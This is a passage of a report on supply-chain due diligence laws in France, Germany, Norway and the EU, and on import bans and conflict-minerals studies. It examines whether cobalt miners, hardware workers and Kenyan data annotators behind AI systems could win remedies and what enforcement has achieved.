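Claims under ordinary negligence law again raise the question of which country's law applies. After a 2012 fire killed more than 250 people at a Karachi factory that supplied the German clothing chain KiK, survivors and relatives sued KiK in Dortmund. The court applied Pakistani law and in 2019 dismissed the claim as too late. The Yves Rocher workers overcame the same obstacle because French law had a rule strong enough to displace the Turkish one. A Congolese miner who sued a Dutch or Irish company would probably have to rely on Congolese law, which makes people liable for harm caused by their fault but imposes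 no specific duty on distant buyers.

### How a miner would have to plead

A cobalt miner with a crushed leg would first have to find a defendant that the French law covers. It covers none of the big American technology companies, so the most likely defendant is a French group that buys servers or batteries. The miner would have to show that the group's plan was required to cover the mine, which depends on the disputed meaning of "established commercial relationship", and that the plan left out a known risk. Reports by Amnesty International and others would make the second point fairly easy to prove.

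The claim would probably fail on causation. The miner would need to show that the company's products contained metal from his mine, which is hard because refiners mix ore from many sources. He would also need to show that better vigilance by the company would have made the mine safer. Yves Rocher had a majority stake in its subsidiary, and the managers there answered its emails, whereas a battery buyer has no stake in the mine and no such contact with its managers.

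French law partly addresses this by allowing courts to compensate the loss of a chance, as Yves Rocher's lawyers themselves pointed out. If proper vigilance would have had a one in ten chance of preventing an injury with damages of €50,000, the miner would get €5,000, but he would need evidence for the one in ten estimate.

The pending case against the supermarket group Casino could show how far down a supply chain liability extends. Indigenous communities in Brazil are seeking compensation for a lost opportunity, among other things, because Casino allegedly failed to address deforestation by the cattle industry that supplies it. Cattle pass from ranch to ranch much as ore passes from depot to depot, so a win for the communities would help miners more than the Yves Rocher judgment does.

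A campaign group could more easily seek an injunction requiring the company to include cobalt or tantalum in its risk map, since it would not have to prove any injury. The injunction might eventually improve conditions at the mine, but it would not compensate an injured miner.

### How an annotator would have to plead

A Kenyan employed by Teleperformance has a far better case, because the parent company controls her employer, as Yves Rocher controlled the employer in its case. Her lawyer would compare the group's vigilance plans for the years she worked there with what the company already knew, starting with the 2019 notice and the Colombian inquiry. The company would be at fault if the plans failed to assess psychological harm among people who view violent material. Medical records would have to establish the harm and, if she had moderated Facebook posts before, separate it from the effects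 of that earlier work.

To prove causation, she would need to show what the parent could have changed, such as the time staff spend on violent material, their targets or their access to counselling. Much of that evidence is in contracts between the group and its clients. The second Uganda case helps here because in September 2025 the court ordered TotalEnergies to hand over documents, including some held by its subsidiaries, or pay €1,000 for each day of delay. Friends of the Earth France's *Victory! French court orders disclosure of evidence in Total Uganda case* (2025), a claimant's account, stresses that the residents still bear the burden of proof. The residents had spent more than a year trying to get the documents, and their case was still open in June 2026, according to Africanews' *East Africa* (2026).

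A worker who leaves her Kenyan employer and accepts a payment in return for giving up all claims against it may also lose her claim against the parent company in Paris, as 72 of the Turkish workers did. A Kenyan law that shielded clients should matter much less in Paris, since the court there has already refused to let foreign law defeat a vigilance claim.

Someone who labelled text for OpenAI at Sama has no claim under the French law, because the law does not cover OpenAI and a French company that subscribes to ChatGPT did not contribute to her working conditions. Her best chance is to argue in a Nairobi court, as the moderators do, that the client that controlled her work was her employer.

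## What regulators have enforced

The French law has no supervising authority, so victims and campaign groups have to enforce it by suing. Germany and Norway gave enforcement to public regulators, and every EU state must have a regulator by the time the directive applies. BAFA, the German office, has the most detailed public record. By mid-September 2025 it had begun 1,811 checks on companies under the Supply Chain Act and issued one formal order.

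### BAFA's powers and the fines

BAFA mainly licenses exports and pays out subsidies. Under the Supply Chain Act it can check any company the Act covers, on its own initiative or after a tip. If someone makes a credible claim that a company's breach has violated their rights, or is about to, BAFA must investigate. Its staff can demand documents, summon people and enter business premises. They can give a company three months to submit a plan for ending a breach, and impose a penalty payment of up to €50,000 if it doesn't comply.

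Fines are separate and punish past breaches, and the Act lists thirteen offences. The table gives the highest fines for a company today and what would remain under a bill the German cabinet adopted in September 2025.

| Breach | Highest fine today | Under the 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Not acting to end a violation in the company's own business or at a direct supplier | €8 million, or 2% of yearly turnover if that exceeds €400 million | Unchanged |
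| No plan to end or reduce harm at an indirect supplier | €8 million | Unchanged |
| No preventive measures, or no complaints procedure | €8 million | Unchanged |
| No proper risk analysis | €5 million | No fine |
| Ignoring BAFA's order to submit a plan | €5 million | No fine |
| No yearly report | €100,000 | Duty abolished |

The 2% rule does not extend to indirect suppliers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €400 million for tolerating forced labour at a direct supplier. For the same abuse at a mine or chip factory further up the chain, it could be fined at most €8 million, for having no plan. Most workplaces behind an AI system belong to indirect suppliers of the companies the Act covers. A large enough fine can also shut a company out of public contracts for up to three years, which could cost a cloud company more than the fine.

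### The record by year

In October 2025, the German government described BAFA's work in reply to 82 questions from the opposition party Die Linke (Bundesregierung, 2025). It said the Act covered about 5,200 companies.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks begun by BAFA | 492 | 851 | 468 |
| Applications from people who say a company violated their rights | 58 | 130 | 94 |
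| Tips | 4 | 155 | 116 |
| Company reports received | 50 | 800 | 587 (to end of August) |
| Formal orders | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Staff in the supply chain department, in August | 69 | 96 | 88 |

Most of the checks were about paperwork. In 1,036 of them, BAFA asked whether the company had made someone responsible for due diligence and set up a complaints procedure. Another 367 covered the yearly risk analysis and the policy statement, and in 238 BAFA checked whether the Act applied to the company. The remaining 170, about one in eleven, dealt with what a company had done about a specific risk. BAFA had never used its right to enter premises, and it was not examining the 1,437 company reports it had received.

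The only order went to a transport and logistics company with 1,000 to 3,000 employees. It concerned internal responsibility and the complaints procedure, and the company complied.

Of the 557 complaints, 76% were unrelated to the Act's duties or concerned companies it does not cover. BAFA took up 74 and had closed 46 of those by the end of August 2025. None of the 74 led to an order, a penalty payment, a warning or a fine. The government gave no separate figure for fines from BAFA's other checks, and no such fine is publicly known.

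BAFA says its approach is cooperative and gives equal weight to helping companies and checking on them. A company that corrects a fault after a letter from BAFA would not appear in the figures for orders and fines, so a low count does not prove that nothing changed. BAFA publishes little about individual cases, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

### Minerals, electronics and data work

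The government also sorted the figures by the industry of the company concerned.

| Industry | BAFA checks | Applications | Tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics and telecommunications | 164 | 20 | 14 |
| Information technology | 52 | 12 | 11 |
| Mining and quarrying | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| All industries | 1,811 | 282 | 275 |

Electronics and telecommunications received 9% of the checks, including 26 on makers of electronic components. The categories describe the German company, not the supplier where the harm took place, so a check on a software firm could be about its annotation contractors or its office cleaners. There is no category for data annotation.

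Half of the 282 applications concerned alleged violations in Germany. Thirteen concerned mainland China, and one each concerned Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines. None concerned the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Taiwan or South Korea, although investigators have documented serious harm in the mines, annotation offices or chip factories of all four.

The best-known minerals case is about copper, which data centres use in large amounts. In October 2025, BAFA was still examining the copper producer Aurubis over imports from Mexico and Panama, where residents blame mines for polluted water and damage to their health. Another complaint named Amazon, but it concerned garment factories in Bangladesh rather than the company's servers.

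The lack of applications about harm in Congo and Kenya probably reflects how hard it is to complain. BAFA's online form exists in English and French, so a Kenyan labeller or a Congolese miner who reads French could fill it in. The bigger obstacle is that they rarely know which German company buys what they produce. The Act does not require companies to disclose their suppliers, and BAFA does not publish a list of the companies it supervises.

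### What complainants experienced

*Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, a study by the German Protestant development agency Brot für die Welt, gives the fullest account of the Act's first two years from the complainants' side. It draws on 13 complaints to companies and eight to BAFA, made with affected people and partner organisations.

Most companies answered quickly, but their replies were usually incomplete or non-binding. Some denied without explanation that they bought from the supplier, which left the workers with nobody to complain to. Most complaint channels did not work in local languages, and many required written complaints from people who could barely read. Workers also feared dismissal if they gave their names. In one of the 13 cases, talks with the company led to better conditions.

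BAFA followed up on concrete tips regardless of who sent them. But for a long time it refused to let complainants see the files on their own cases, a basic right under German administrative law, and it told them little about what would happen next. Members of parliament from Die Linke said one request to see the file on the Amazon complaint had gone unanswered from November 2024 into the summer of 2025.

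Brot für die Welt knew of only one case in which BAFA had secured a real remedy for the people affected. In 2023 lorry drivers for a Polish haulier went on strike at the Gräfenhausen motorway services in Hesse over unpaid wages. BAFA approached the companies whose goods they carried, and the drivers eventually got their money. Unlike an annotator working from home in Nairobi, the drivers were in Germany, the press could visit them, and they could find out whose freight they were carrying.

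Brot für die Welt wants a stronger law and chose the cases in its study, so the study cannot show how the average complaint fares. But people who complain without help may do worse than those in the study, who had professional support. According to government figures, 53 of the 66 affected people whose complaints fell under the Act had visible support from a union or campaign group.

BAFA's requirement that applicants identify themselves is a particular problem for data workers, though the agency can black out parts of the file. In April 2025 it rejected an application by five Palestinians because their lawyers had not submitted powers of attorney signed with the applicants' names. Workers bound by confidentiality agreements like those at Sama can still send an anonymous tip, but a tip gives them no right to an investigation or to learn the result.

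### How Germany reduced enforcement

In April 2025 Germany's incoming governing parties agreed to abolish the reporting duty and to punish only "massive human rights violations" until a law based on the EU directive replaced the Act. On 3 September the cabinet adopted a bill to do this. According to the council that reviews the cost of new German laws, the government gave business and civil society associations half a day to comment.

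The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025) would end the reporting duty retroactively to January 2023. It would keep four of the thirteen offences and apply them only to human rights, no longer to environmental risks. The government argued that German companies should not bear a heavier burden than their European competitors while waiting for the directive. It stressed that the due diligence duties would stay.

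The government estimated that the bill would save companies just €4.1 million a year in total, or about €800 each, since even a high-risk company needs only about 30 hours to write its report. Many companies complain more about the cost of due diligence itself, which the bill does not reduce.

Dropping the fine for a missing risk analysis could weaken the offences that remain. The duty to take preventive measures begins when a company finds a risk in its analysis, so a company that never does an analysis would be hard to fine for failing to take them. BAFA could still order it to carry out an analysis, but could then demand only penalty payments of up to €50,000 each.

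On 26 September 2025, before parliament had acted on the bill, the economy ministry, which supervises BAFA, told it to stop examining reports and to impose fines only for serious allegations, in current as well as future cases. The federal government explained that "massive" violations meant breaches of due diligence in which someone's rights had actually been violated, whichever right it was. The instruction therefore allows fines in fewer cases than the bill, which would still permit them for a missing complaints procedure or for neglecting prevention before anyone is hurt.

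The case against the ministry's instruction seems stronger than the case for it, because the instruction rules out fines that parliament wrote into the Act and has not removed. The ministry can argue that German authorities have discretion over whether to pursue an administrative offence. The counterargument is that discretion means weighing each case, whereas the ministry ruled out fines for whole groups of cases in advance.

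BAFA's online reporting form went offline on 7 November, and the Bundestag first debated the bill on 16 January 2026, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). Parliament had not voted by August. Companies were therefore still legally required to report, but they had no form for doing so and faced no fine if they did not.

In July 2026 the coalition decided to write the EU rules, including their much higher size thresholds, into German law that autumn, but the bill was late. In November, Otten (2026), in *JETZT*, an appeal by the environmental group Robin Wood, asked supporters to write to the justice minister because her ministry was deciding whether companies would be liable for damages. Koch (2026), in *Lieferkettengesetz*, reported in early December that the government was still working to weaken the Act, while Germanwatch,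 Misereor and Oxfam were asking for a right to damages to be added.

### Staffing at BAFA

BAFA's supply chain department has 101 posts. In August 2026, 83 were filled, but only 38 people worked on supply chain control, according to figures the ministry gave to the investigative programme behind ZDFheute's *Reiche und die Lieferketten*. That is one person for about 137 companies. A year earlier the department had 84 people, excluding those on loan to other work. The two counts may define the work differently, but the gap between 84 and 38 is so wide that this probably does not explain all of it.

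In an internal letter, the ministry welcomed the fact that BAFA was using the department's staff in other areas. Two people were running all eight of the department's units, and BAFA's vice-president had been acting head of the department for more than two years. ZDFheute quotes Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law at Trier, who sees a problem for the rule of law if an authority no longer has the staff to enforce a statute.

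In October 2025 the government told parliament that the BAFA department's staffing, then 88 people, was sufficient for the Act as it stood. It also said in its bill that ending the reporting duty would not reduce the staff BAFA needs, partly because BAFA would spend more time advising companies. Both statements would make it harder for the government to argue that BAFA needs fewer people now that it has stopped examining reports and rarely considers fines.

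### Norway

The Norwegian Consumer Authority supervises the Transparency Act, and companies can appeal its decisions to a tribunal, the Market Council. The authority first tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, it can order the company to act and set a penalty for delay. It can fine a company outright only for repeated breaches of the duties to publish a yearly account and to answer questions from the public. A company that publishes its account on time but does poor due diligence is therefore at less immediate risk of a fine than one that publishes nothing.

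The authority spent the law's first year mainly on guidance. It then began checking companies, starting with whether they had published their due diligence accounts, which are due by 30 June each year. It is not known to have made a decision about cobalt, chip factories or data annotation, but a complaint could lead to one. Someone who asks a cloud company about recruitment debt among the people who build its servers can complain to the authority if the company does not answer. Unlike an applicant to BAFA, they do not need to have suffered harm.

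### Supervisors and fines under the EU directive

Each EU state must name at least one authority to supervise compliance with the directive. An EU company is supervised by the state where it has its registered office. A non-EU company is supervised by the state where it has a branch. If it has no branch, or has branches in several states, it is supervised by the state where it earns most of its EU turnover. An American developer that signs its European contracts through an Irish subsidiary could therefore be supervised by Ireland, depending on how regulators decide where the turnover arises.

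The supervisors must be able to demand information, inspect companies, order them to end breaches and impose fines. Anyone may send them a "substantiated concern", and they must assess it and explain their decision. People with a legitimate interest can then challenge the decision in court. COSU Legal (2026), a law firm that wrote a memorandum for campaign groups, expects the changes Germany must make by July 2028 to include more effective supervision and stronger rights for complainants.

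The 2024 text of the directive required states to set their maximum fine at no less than 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. Omnibus I replaced this with a cap of 3%, which is €45 million for a company just above the €1.5 billion threshold and $10.5 billion for Alphabet, which had revenue of $350 billion in 2024. Unlike the German Act, the directive does not reserve the higher fines for breaches involving direct suppliers, so a company could be fined as much for neglecting a mine as for neglecting its own contractor. France, whose Constitutional Council struck down the fine in the vigilance law, will have to create both a penalty and a supervisor.

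The German record suggests that high maximum fines have little effect if an authority does not use them. The directive requires supervisors to be independent, but its wording mainly addresses influence from companies and other market interests, so it may not prevent a ministry from telling its own agency to hold back. States must also give supervisors adequate resources, and campaign groups could use that requirement against a government that left posts vacant and moved staff to other work.

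### Import bans

Customs officers have enforced import bans far more often than regulators have enforced due diligence laws, because customs officers do not have to show that the importer was careless. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, US customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, involves forced labour. An importer whose shipment they detain must either trace the goods and show that they have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, or provide clear and convincing evidence that nobody was forced to work.

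By August 2025, American customs had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion under the Act and refused entry to around 10,000 of them. Electronics accounted for most of the value, but mainly because customs counts solar panels as electronics, so the figures are weak evidence about servers. Many of the panels came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand and could contain polysilicon from Xinjiang. Customs could still stop a server, since it contains aluminium and copper, which the American government has made enforcement priorities.

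An import ban can also lead to remedies for workers. In 2020 the United States blocked gloves from Top Glove, a Malaysian manufacturer, over signs of forced labour. The company repaid its migrant workers more than $30 million in recruitment fees, and customs lifted the ban the following year. Taiwan's recent steps on recruitment fees followed an American ban on Giant bicycles. In both cases the manufacturer depended on American buyers and could satisfy customs by repaying fees. A refiner in Xinjiang that cannot leave a state labour programme does not have that option and is more likely to sell elsewhere.

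The EU Forced Labour Regulation applies from 14 December 2027. It bans the sale in the EU, and the export, of any product made with forced labour, whatever the size of the company, so it will cover AI hardware firms too small for the due diligence directive. It does not presume that goods from any region were made with forced labour. The European Commission must prove forced labour outside the EU, and national authorities must prove it inside, so the EU will probably block much less than the United States does. If the forced labour concerns only a replaceable part, any order against the product covers only that part, so a server maker might have to change a circuit board instead of scrapping the server.

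Neither ban is suited to data annotation, because there is no cargo for customs to inspect. The American ban covers "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise", and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that "articles" in another section of the same 1930 Tariff Act meant material things and did not include digital files. The case concerned ClearCorrect, whose staff in Pakistan made digital models of teeth and sent them to Texas, where the company used them to make dental aligners. The ruling does not settle the meaning of the forced labour ban, but it would make the ban difficult to apply to data labels sent from Nairobi.

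The EU regulation defines a product broadly, as any item that has a monetary value and can be traded. The EU Court of Justice has treated software as goods in a dispute over compensation for a sales agent whose contract had ended, so a lawyer might argue that a finished dataset is a product too. But a developer that pays people to label its own data is buying a service, so that argument would not help those workers. Even for a dataset, an authority would have to prove forced labour, which is not what most annotators complain of.

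## Studies of what these laws have changed

The number of fines and stopped shipments does not show whether workers are better off. The best statistical evidence on that comes from studies of section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 reporting law on conflict minerals. Economists have studied its effects on miners and their neighbours in far more detail than those of any European law. Section 1502 is an imperfect stand-in for the European laws, because a company can comply without doing anything to improve a mine.

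### Infant deaths near tin and tantalum mines

Many buyers left eastern Congo years before the American law required the first company reports in 2014. In 2011 two electronics industry groups, whose members included Apple, Microsoft and Nokia, stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their metal had no link to the conflict. A Malaysian smelter that had taken up to 80% of the region's tin then stopped buying there, as Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt explain in *More legislation, more violence?* (2018). The Congolese president had already imposed a six-month ban on artisanal mining in three eastern provinces, probably in response to the law. Chinese buyers stayed but paid much less than the world price.

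Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, estimated how restrictions on Congolese conflict minerals affected infant deaths. They studied 7,697 infants born between 2007 and 2012, using a health survey in which mothers listed their children's births and deaths. The exposed villages were within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine, inside the zone covered by the Congolese ban or the American government's map of conflict mines. They compared these villages with others in the same zone but further from such mines, and with villages near such mines outside the zone.

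Before the law, about 60 of every 1,000 infants in the exposed villages died before their first birthday. Using both comparisons together, Parker and colleagues estimate that the law raised this to 146, an increase of 143%. Using only the villages in the same zone, they estimate an increase of 43%, or 26 more deaths per 1,000 births. The estimates differ because infant deaths fell near mines outside the zone while the tin price was rising, and the higher estimate assumes that the exposed villages would have shared in that improvement without the law. Parker and colleagues call 143% conservative, which is hard to accept when their narrower comparison gives less than a third of it.

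Only 23 villages were exposed, and two of the six main estimates are no longer statistically significant once the economists account for similarities between villages in the same territory. The data also end too early to show whether families later recovered. Still, other results suggest that lost income was the cause. Infant deaths did not rise near gold mines, where smugglers kept the trade going. The share of mothers who slept under mosquito nets was 18 percentage points lower in exposed villages than expected from the comparison. Deaths also rose near mines that no armed group controlled, which the law was never meant to shut down.

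### Violence and the choice of starting date

Section 1502 was meant to weaken armed groups, so most researchers have studied its effect on violence. Stoop and colleagues followed 70 territories in eastern Congo month by month from 2004 to 2015, using the locations of 2,282 artisanal mines. In an affected territory with the average number of gold mines, about 47, the law raised the chance of at least one battle in a given month by 44%, from about 13% to 18%. It raised the chance of looting by 51% and of violence against civilians by 28%. Territories without gold mines saw no clear increase.

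Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim had proposed an explanation in an earlier study. They argued that armed groups that taxed a tin mine had an interest in keeping it running. When the buyers left, the groups robbed civilians or fought over gold mines, because gold is easy to smuggle. Jeffrey Bloem (2023), in *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, looked at Congo and all its neighbours together and found no fall in conflict. He also suspects that earlier studies underestimated the harm inside Congo, because violence spilled over into the territories they used for comparison.

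Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024). They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and compared mining areas in the ten countries the law covers with other areas from 2010 to 2019. After 2014, conflict in the covered mining areas fell by about 35% relative to the other areas. In eastern Congo, it fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, but there was weak evidence that it rose near gold mines. More companies also bought from smelters after the smelters passed a conflict-free audit. Baik and colleagues argue that the law could work only after companies had to file reports and had learned to trace their metal.

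Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, extended the analysis to 2022 and dispute this.

| Study | Start of the law's effect | Years covered | Near tin, tantalum and tungsten mines | Near gold mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoop and colleagues | July 2010 | 2004–2015 | No clear rise; perhaps less looting | Battles up 44% |
| Baik and colleagues | 2014 | 2010–2019 | Less conflict | Weak evidence of more conflict |
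| Rockmore and colleagues | July 2010 | 2004–2022 | No consistent effect | Violent events 69% more likely |

Their main objection is that Baik and colleagues have almost no data from before the law. If violence rose from 2010 because buyers left, a study that begins in 2010 uses the higher level as its baseline and counts any later decline as a benefit. The objection seems right about the law's total effect, but it doesn't rule out that the reports themselves did some good after 2014, which is the question Baik and colleagues set out to answer.

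A second objection, from Rockmore and colleagues, is weaker. They point out that a new local monitoring project recorded far more violence from 2017, which inflated the later figures. But extra recorded violence in eastern Congo would hide a fall there, so it cannot explain why Baik and colleagues found one. One of Rockmore and colleagues' checks is also less clear than they suggest. They describe a higher chance of violence in territories with the fewest and the most tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but the coefficients they print for both groups are negative.

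In *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, also found no evidence that the law had reduced violence. The US securities regulator disagreed with some of its findings. Ryan Vaughan, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, worked for GAO, and both analyses use much the same method, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. From a sample of companies' 2023 reports, GAO estimated that 62% of companies that investigated the source of their minerals could not determine it.

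In all these studies, the law's effects are hard to separate from those of other events in the same places. The affected territories are by definition those where armed groups were active, and the M23 rebels captured the capital of North Kivu in 2012 for reasons that had little to do with American reporting rules. The contrast between gold and the other metals, which appears in every study that analyzes them separately, is harder to explain by such events.

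### Germany's imports from the poorest countries

The German Economic Institute, a research body funded by employers' associations and companies, argues that the German Supply Chain Act has already reduced poor countries' trade. *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* (2025), an article by the institute's news service, iwd, reports that Germany's goods imports from the 44 countries the United Nations classes as least developed fell by 22% in 2023, the Act's first year. Germany's total goods imports fell by 10% that year.

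The Act could explain at most that gap in these figures. The institute did not adjust them for prices, and a sharp fall in energy prices in 2023 pulled down the total. The poorest countries sell Germany mostly clothing and very little energy, so removing energy from both figures would probably widen the gap and strengthen the institute's argument.

Other changes in price and demand weaken the evidence that due diligence laws reduced clothing imports. Cotton was much cheaper in 2023 than in 2022, which lowers the value of clothing imports even if the quantity stays the same. Clothing shops had also overstocked in 2022 and ordered less the next year. Clothing imports from Bangladesh, the largest of these suppliers, fell steeply across the EU, although most member states had no due diligence law.

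The trend before 2023 can support either side. Imports from developing countries had been growing faster than total imports, so the fall looks like a sudden break, but trade that rises faster in good years may also fall faster in bad ones. Imports from these countries rose again in 2024, which is harder for the institute to explain because the Act's threshold dropped that January from 3,000 employees in Germany to 1,000. The institute suggests that companies may have doubted that the law would survive, but gives no evidence for this.

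The import figure is compatible with some withdrawal but cannot show that the Act caused any. A better test would compare companies just above and just below the 3,000-employee threshold in 2023, or German and Italian buyers of the same goods from the same country.

The study also has almost no bearing on AI, because it leaves out services such as data annotation and its 44 countries do not include Kenya or Ghana. Congo is included, but most of its cobalt goes to China, and German statistics would record a battery made in China with that cobalt as a Chinese product.

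### Cases that campaigners collected

*Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz?* (Schufft 2026) is the best collection of individual cases under the German Act. Its publishers, the environmental group Germanwatch and the Catholic development agency Misereor, both want a strong law. It draws on written accounts and 21 interviews with people from unions, companies, associations and campaign groups.

A German retailer went to court to block official recognition of a union at its stores in Turkey. After the union and its international partners threatened legal action under the German Act, the company agreed to negotiate, and almost 1,000 workers got a collective agreement with much better pay. Banana workers in Ecuador and Costa Rica complained to four German supermarket chains. One supplier paid wages it had withheld, another stopped using labour brokers, and workers at the suppliers of a third chain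 now receive the minimum wage. Two of the four chains still refuse to work out remedies with the workers.

Two cases are closer to AI hardware. A German car parts maker found, through the risk analysis the Act requires, that Nepalese agency workers had paid recruitment fees. It repaid them, rewrote its contract with the agency and interviewed the next group of workers before and after their flights. A server maker in Taiwan could take the same steps. BAFA also intervened after reports of high arsenic levels near a Moroccan cobalt mine that supplies a German carmaker. Measures to limit the pollution apparently followed immediately, but Schufft gives no later measurements.

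These cases show that the Act can give workers bargaining power, especially when they have a union and know the German buyer's name. They don't show how often this happens, because Schufft looked for examples of the law working. He acknowledges that the effects he found are most direct in companies' own operations, where the companies have the most influence. He also cites a less favorable analysis of company reports by the consulting firm Systain. At least a quarter of the companies reporting in mid-2024 had taken no preventive measures, and more than 80% had found no violations at direct suppliers. Schufft does not consider the second figure credible, and he is probably right.

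In 2025 the German Institute for Human Rights, a publicly funded body, reviewed the research on due diligence laws and the people they are supposed to protect. According to Schufft, it found a shortage of scientific studies. Singsit (2026), in *'Effective' German supply chain law under threat from new proposals*, reports that the institute attributes the shortage to the gradual change the German law is designed to produce. Secrecy is probably another reason. Companies do not have to publish their suppliers, so a researcher who surveys a factory often cannot tell whether a due diligence law covers any of its customers.

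### Whether buyers leave

Opponents of these laws fear that they will drive buyers out of dangerous regions, because checking a supplier there costs money and may uncover something embarrassing, while buying elsewhere may cost little. If enough buyers leave, workers lose their income. Parker and colleagues believe this happened in Congo, where companies chose other sources rather than pay to trace their metal.

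Defenders reply that the European laws require companies to try to improve conditions before they leave. The German Act provides for ending a business relationship only in exceptional cases. Three German companies stopped buying palm oil from a Honduran supplier after complaints over violence against small farmers, but Schufft notes that the complainants had asked for this. Some evidence also suggests that companies can respond to public scrutiny without leaving. Guoman She of HKU Business School studied California's supply chain disclosure law and found that companies checked their suppliers more and that the suppliers' human rights performance improved, most of all under pressure from campaign groups.

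This reply is incomplete, because the rules on leaving protect workers only where a company is already buying. None of the laws obliges a company to start buying from Congo or to renew a contract when it expires, so a cautious buyer can stay away for years without having to justify an exit.

How easily buyers can stop buying from Congo depends on the metal. Leaving was easy in 2011 because eastern Congo supplied only a small part of the world's tin and tungsten, and perhaps 15% of its tantalum. Cobalt buyers cannot easily leave because Congo mines nearly three quarters of the world's supply. But they can refuse cobalt from artisanal miners, so a cautious purchasing policy would mostly hurt those miners. For tantalum, Apple's 2024 instruction to its suppliers to avoid Congo and Rwanda resembles the 2011 boycott.

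The improvement-first approach also fails where rebels control the mine, as M23 does at Rubaya. A buyer has no leverage over an armed group, and the OECD's guidance on minerals calls for immediate suspension when purchases may be financing one. Buyers then have to choose between funding the rebels and cutting off the miners, and studies of section 1502 suggest that cutting off the miners can lead to deaths.

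Annotation work can move much faster than mining because a developer can open accounts for labellers in another country within weeks, while a mining company cannot move its ore. Meta's move from Kenya to Ghana shows how easily this can happen, although no due diligence law prompted it. The buyer's duties still apply after the work moves, but a buyer that wants to avoid the risk altogether could send the work to a rich country or have an AI model do the labelling.

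If pressure from a client raised a Kenyan labeller's pay from $250 to $300 a month, she would gain $600 over a year. If the client left instead and she needed six months to find similar work, she would lose $1,500. On these figures, the pressure benefits her on average only if the chance of the client leaving is below about 29%. Nobody knows the real probability, and it would differ between a client that needs Swahili speakers and one that needs boxes drawn around cars in images.

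### Outcomes nobody has measured

No published study compares the pay or health of annotators at firms with clients covered by these laws with that of annotators at other firms. No one has counted how many annotation contracts ended because of a due diligence law. Repeating the Kenyan surveys, which rely on volunteers, would not be enough to isolate the effect of a law.

Research on hardware has similar gaps. Researchers have documented recruitment debt in Taiwan and Malaysia, but not whether it falls when a buyer comes under the German Act. Nobody has tested whether cobalt miners earn more or have fewer accidents when the refiners that buy their ore pass an audit. Any effect on illness among chip workers could take decades to measure, because cancers appear long after exposure.

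If Germany narrows its Act as planned, researchers could measure some of the law's effects by comparing suppliers of companies it no longer covers with suppliers of companies it still covers. They would need to collect data on wages and fees before parliament changes the law. For the EU directive, they have until the duties begin in July 2029 to record conditions at annotation firms and factories.
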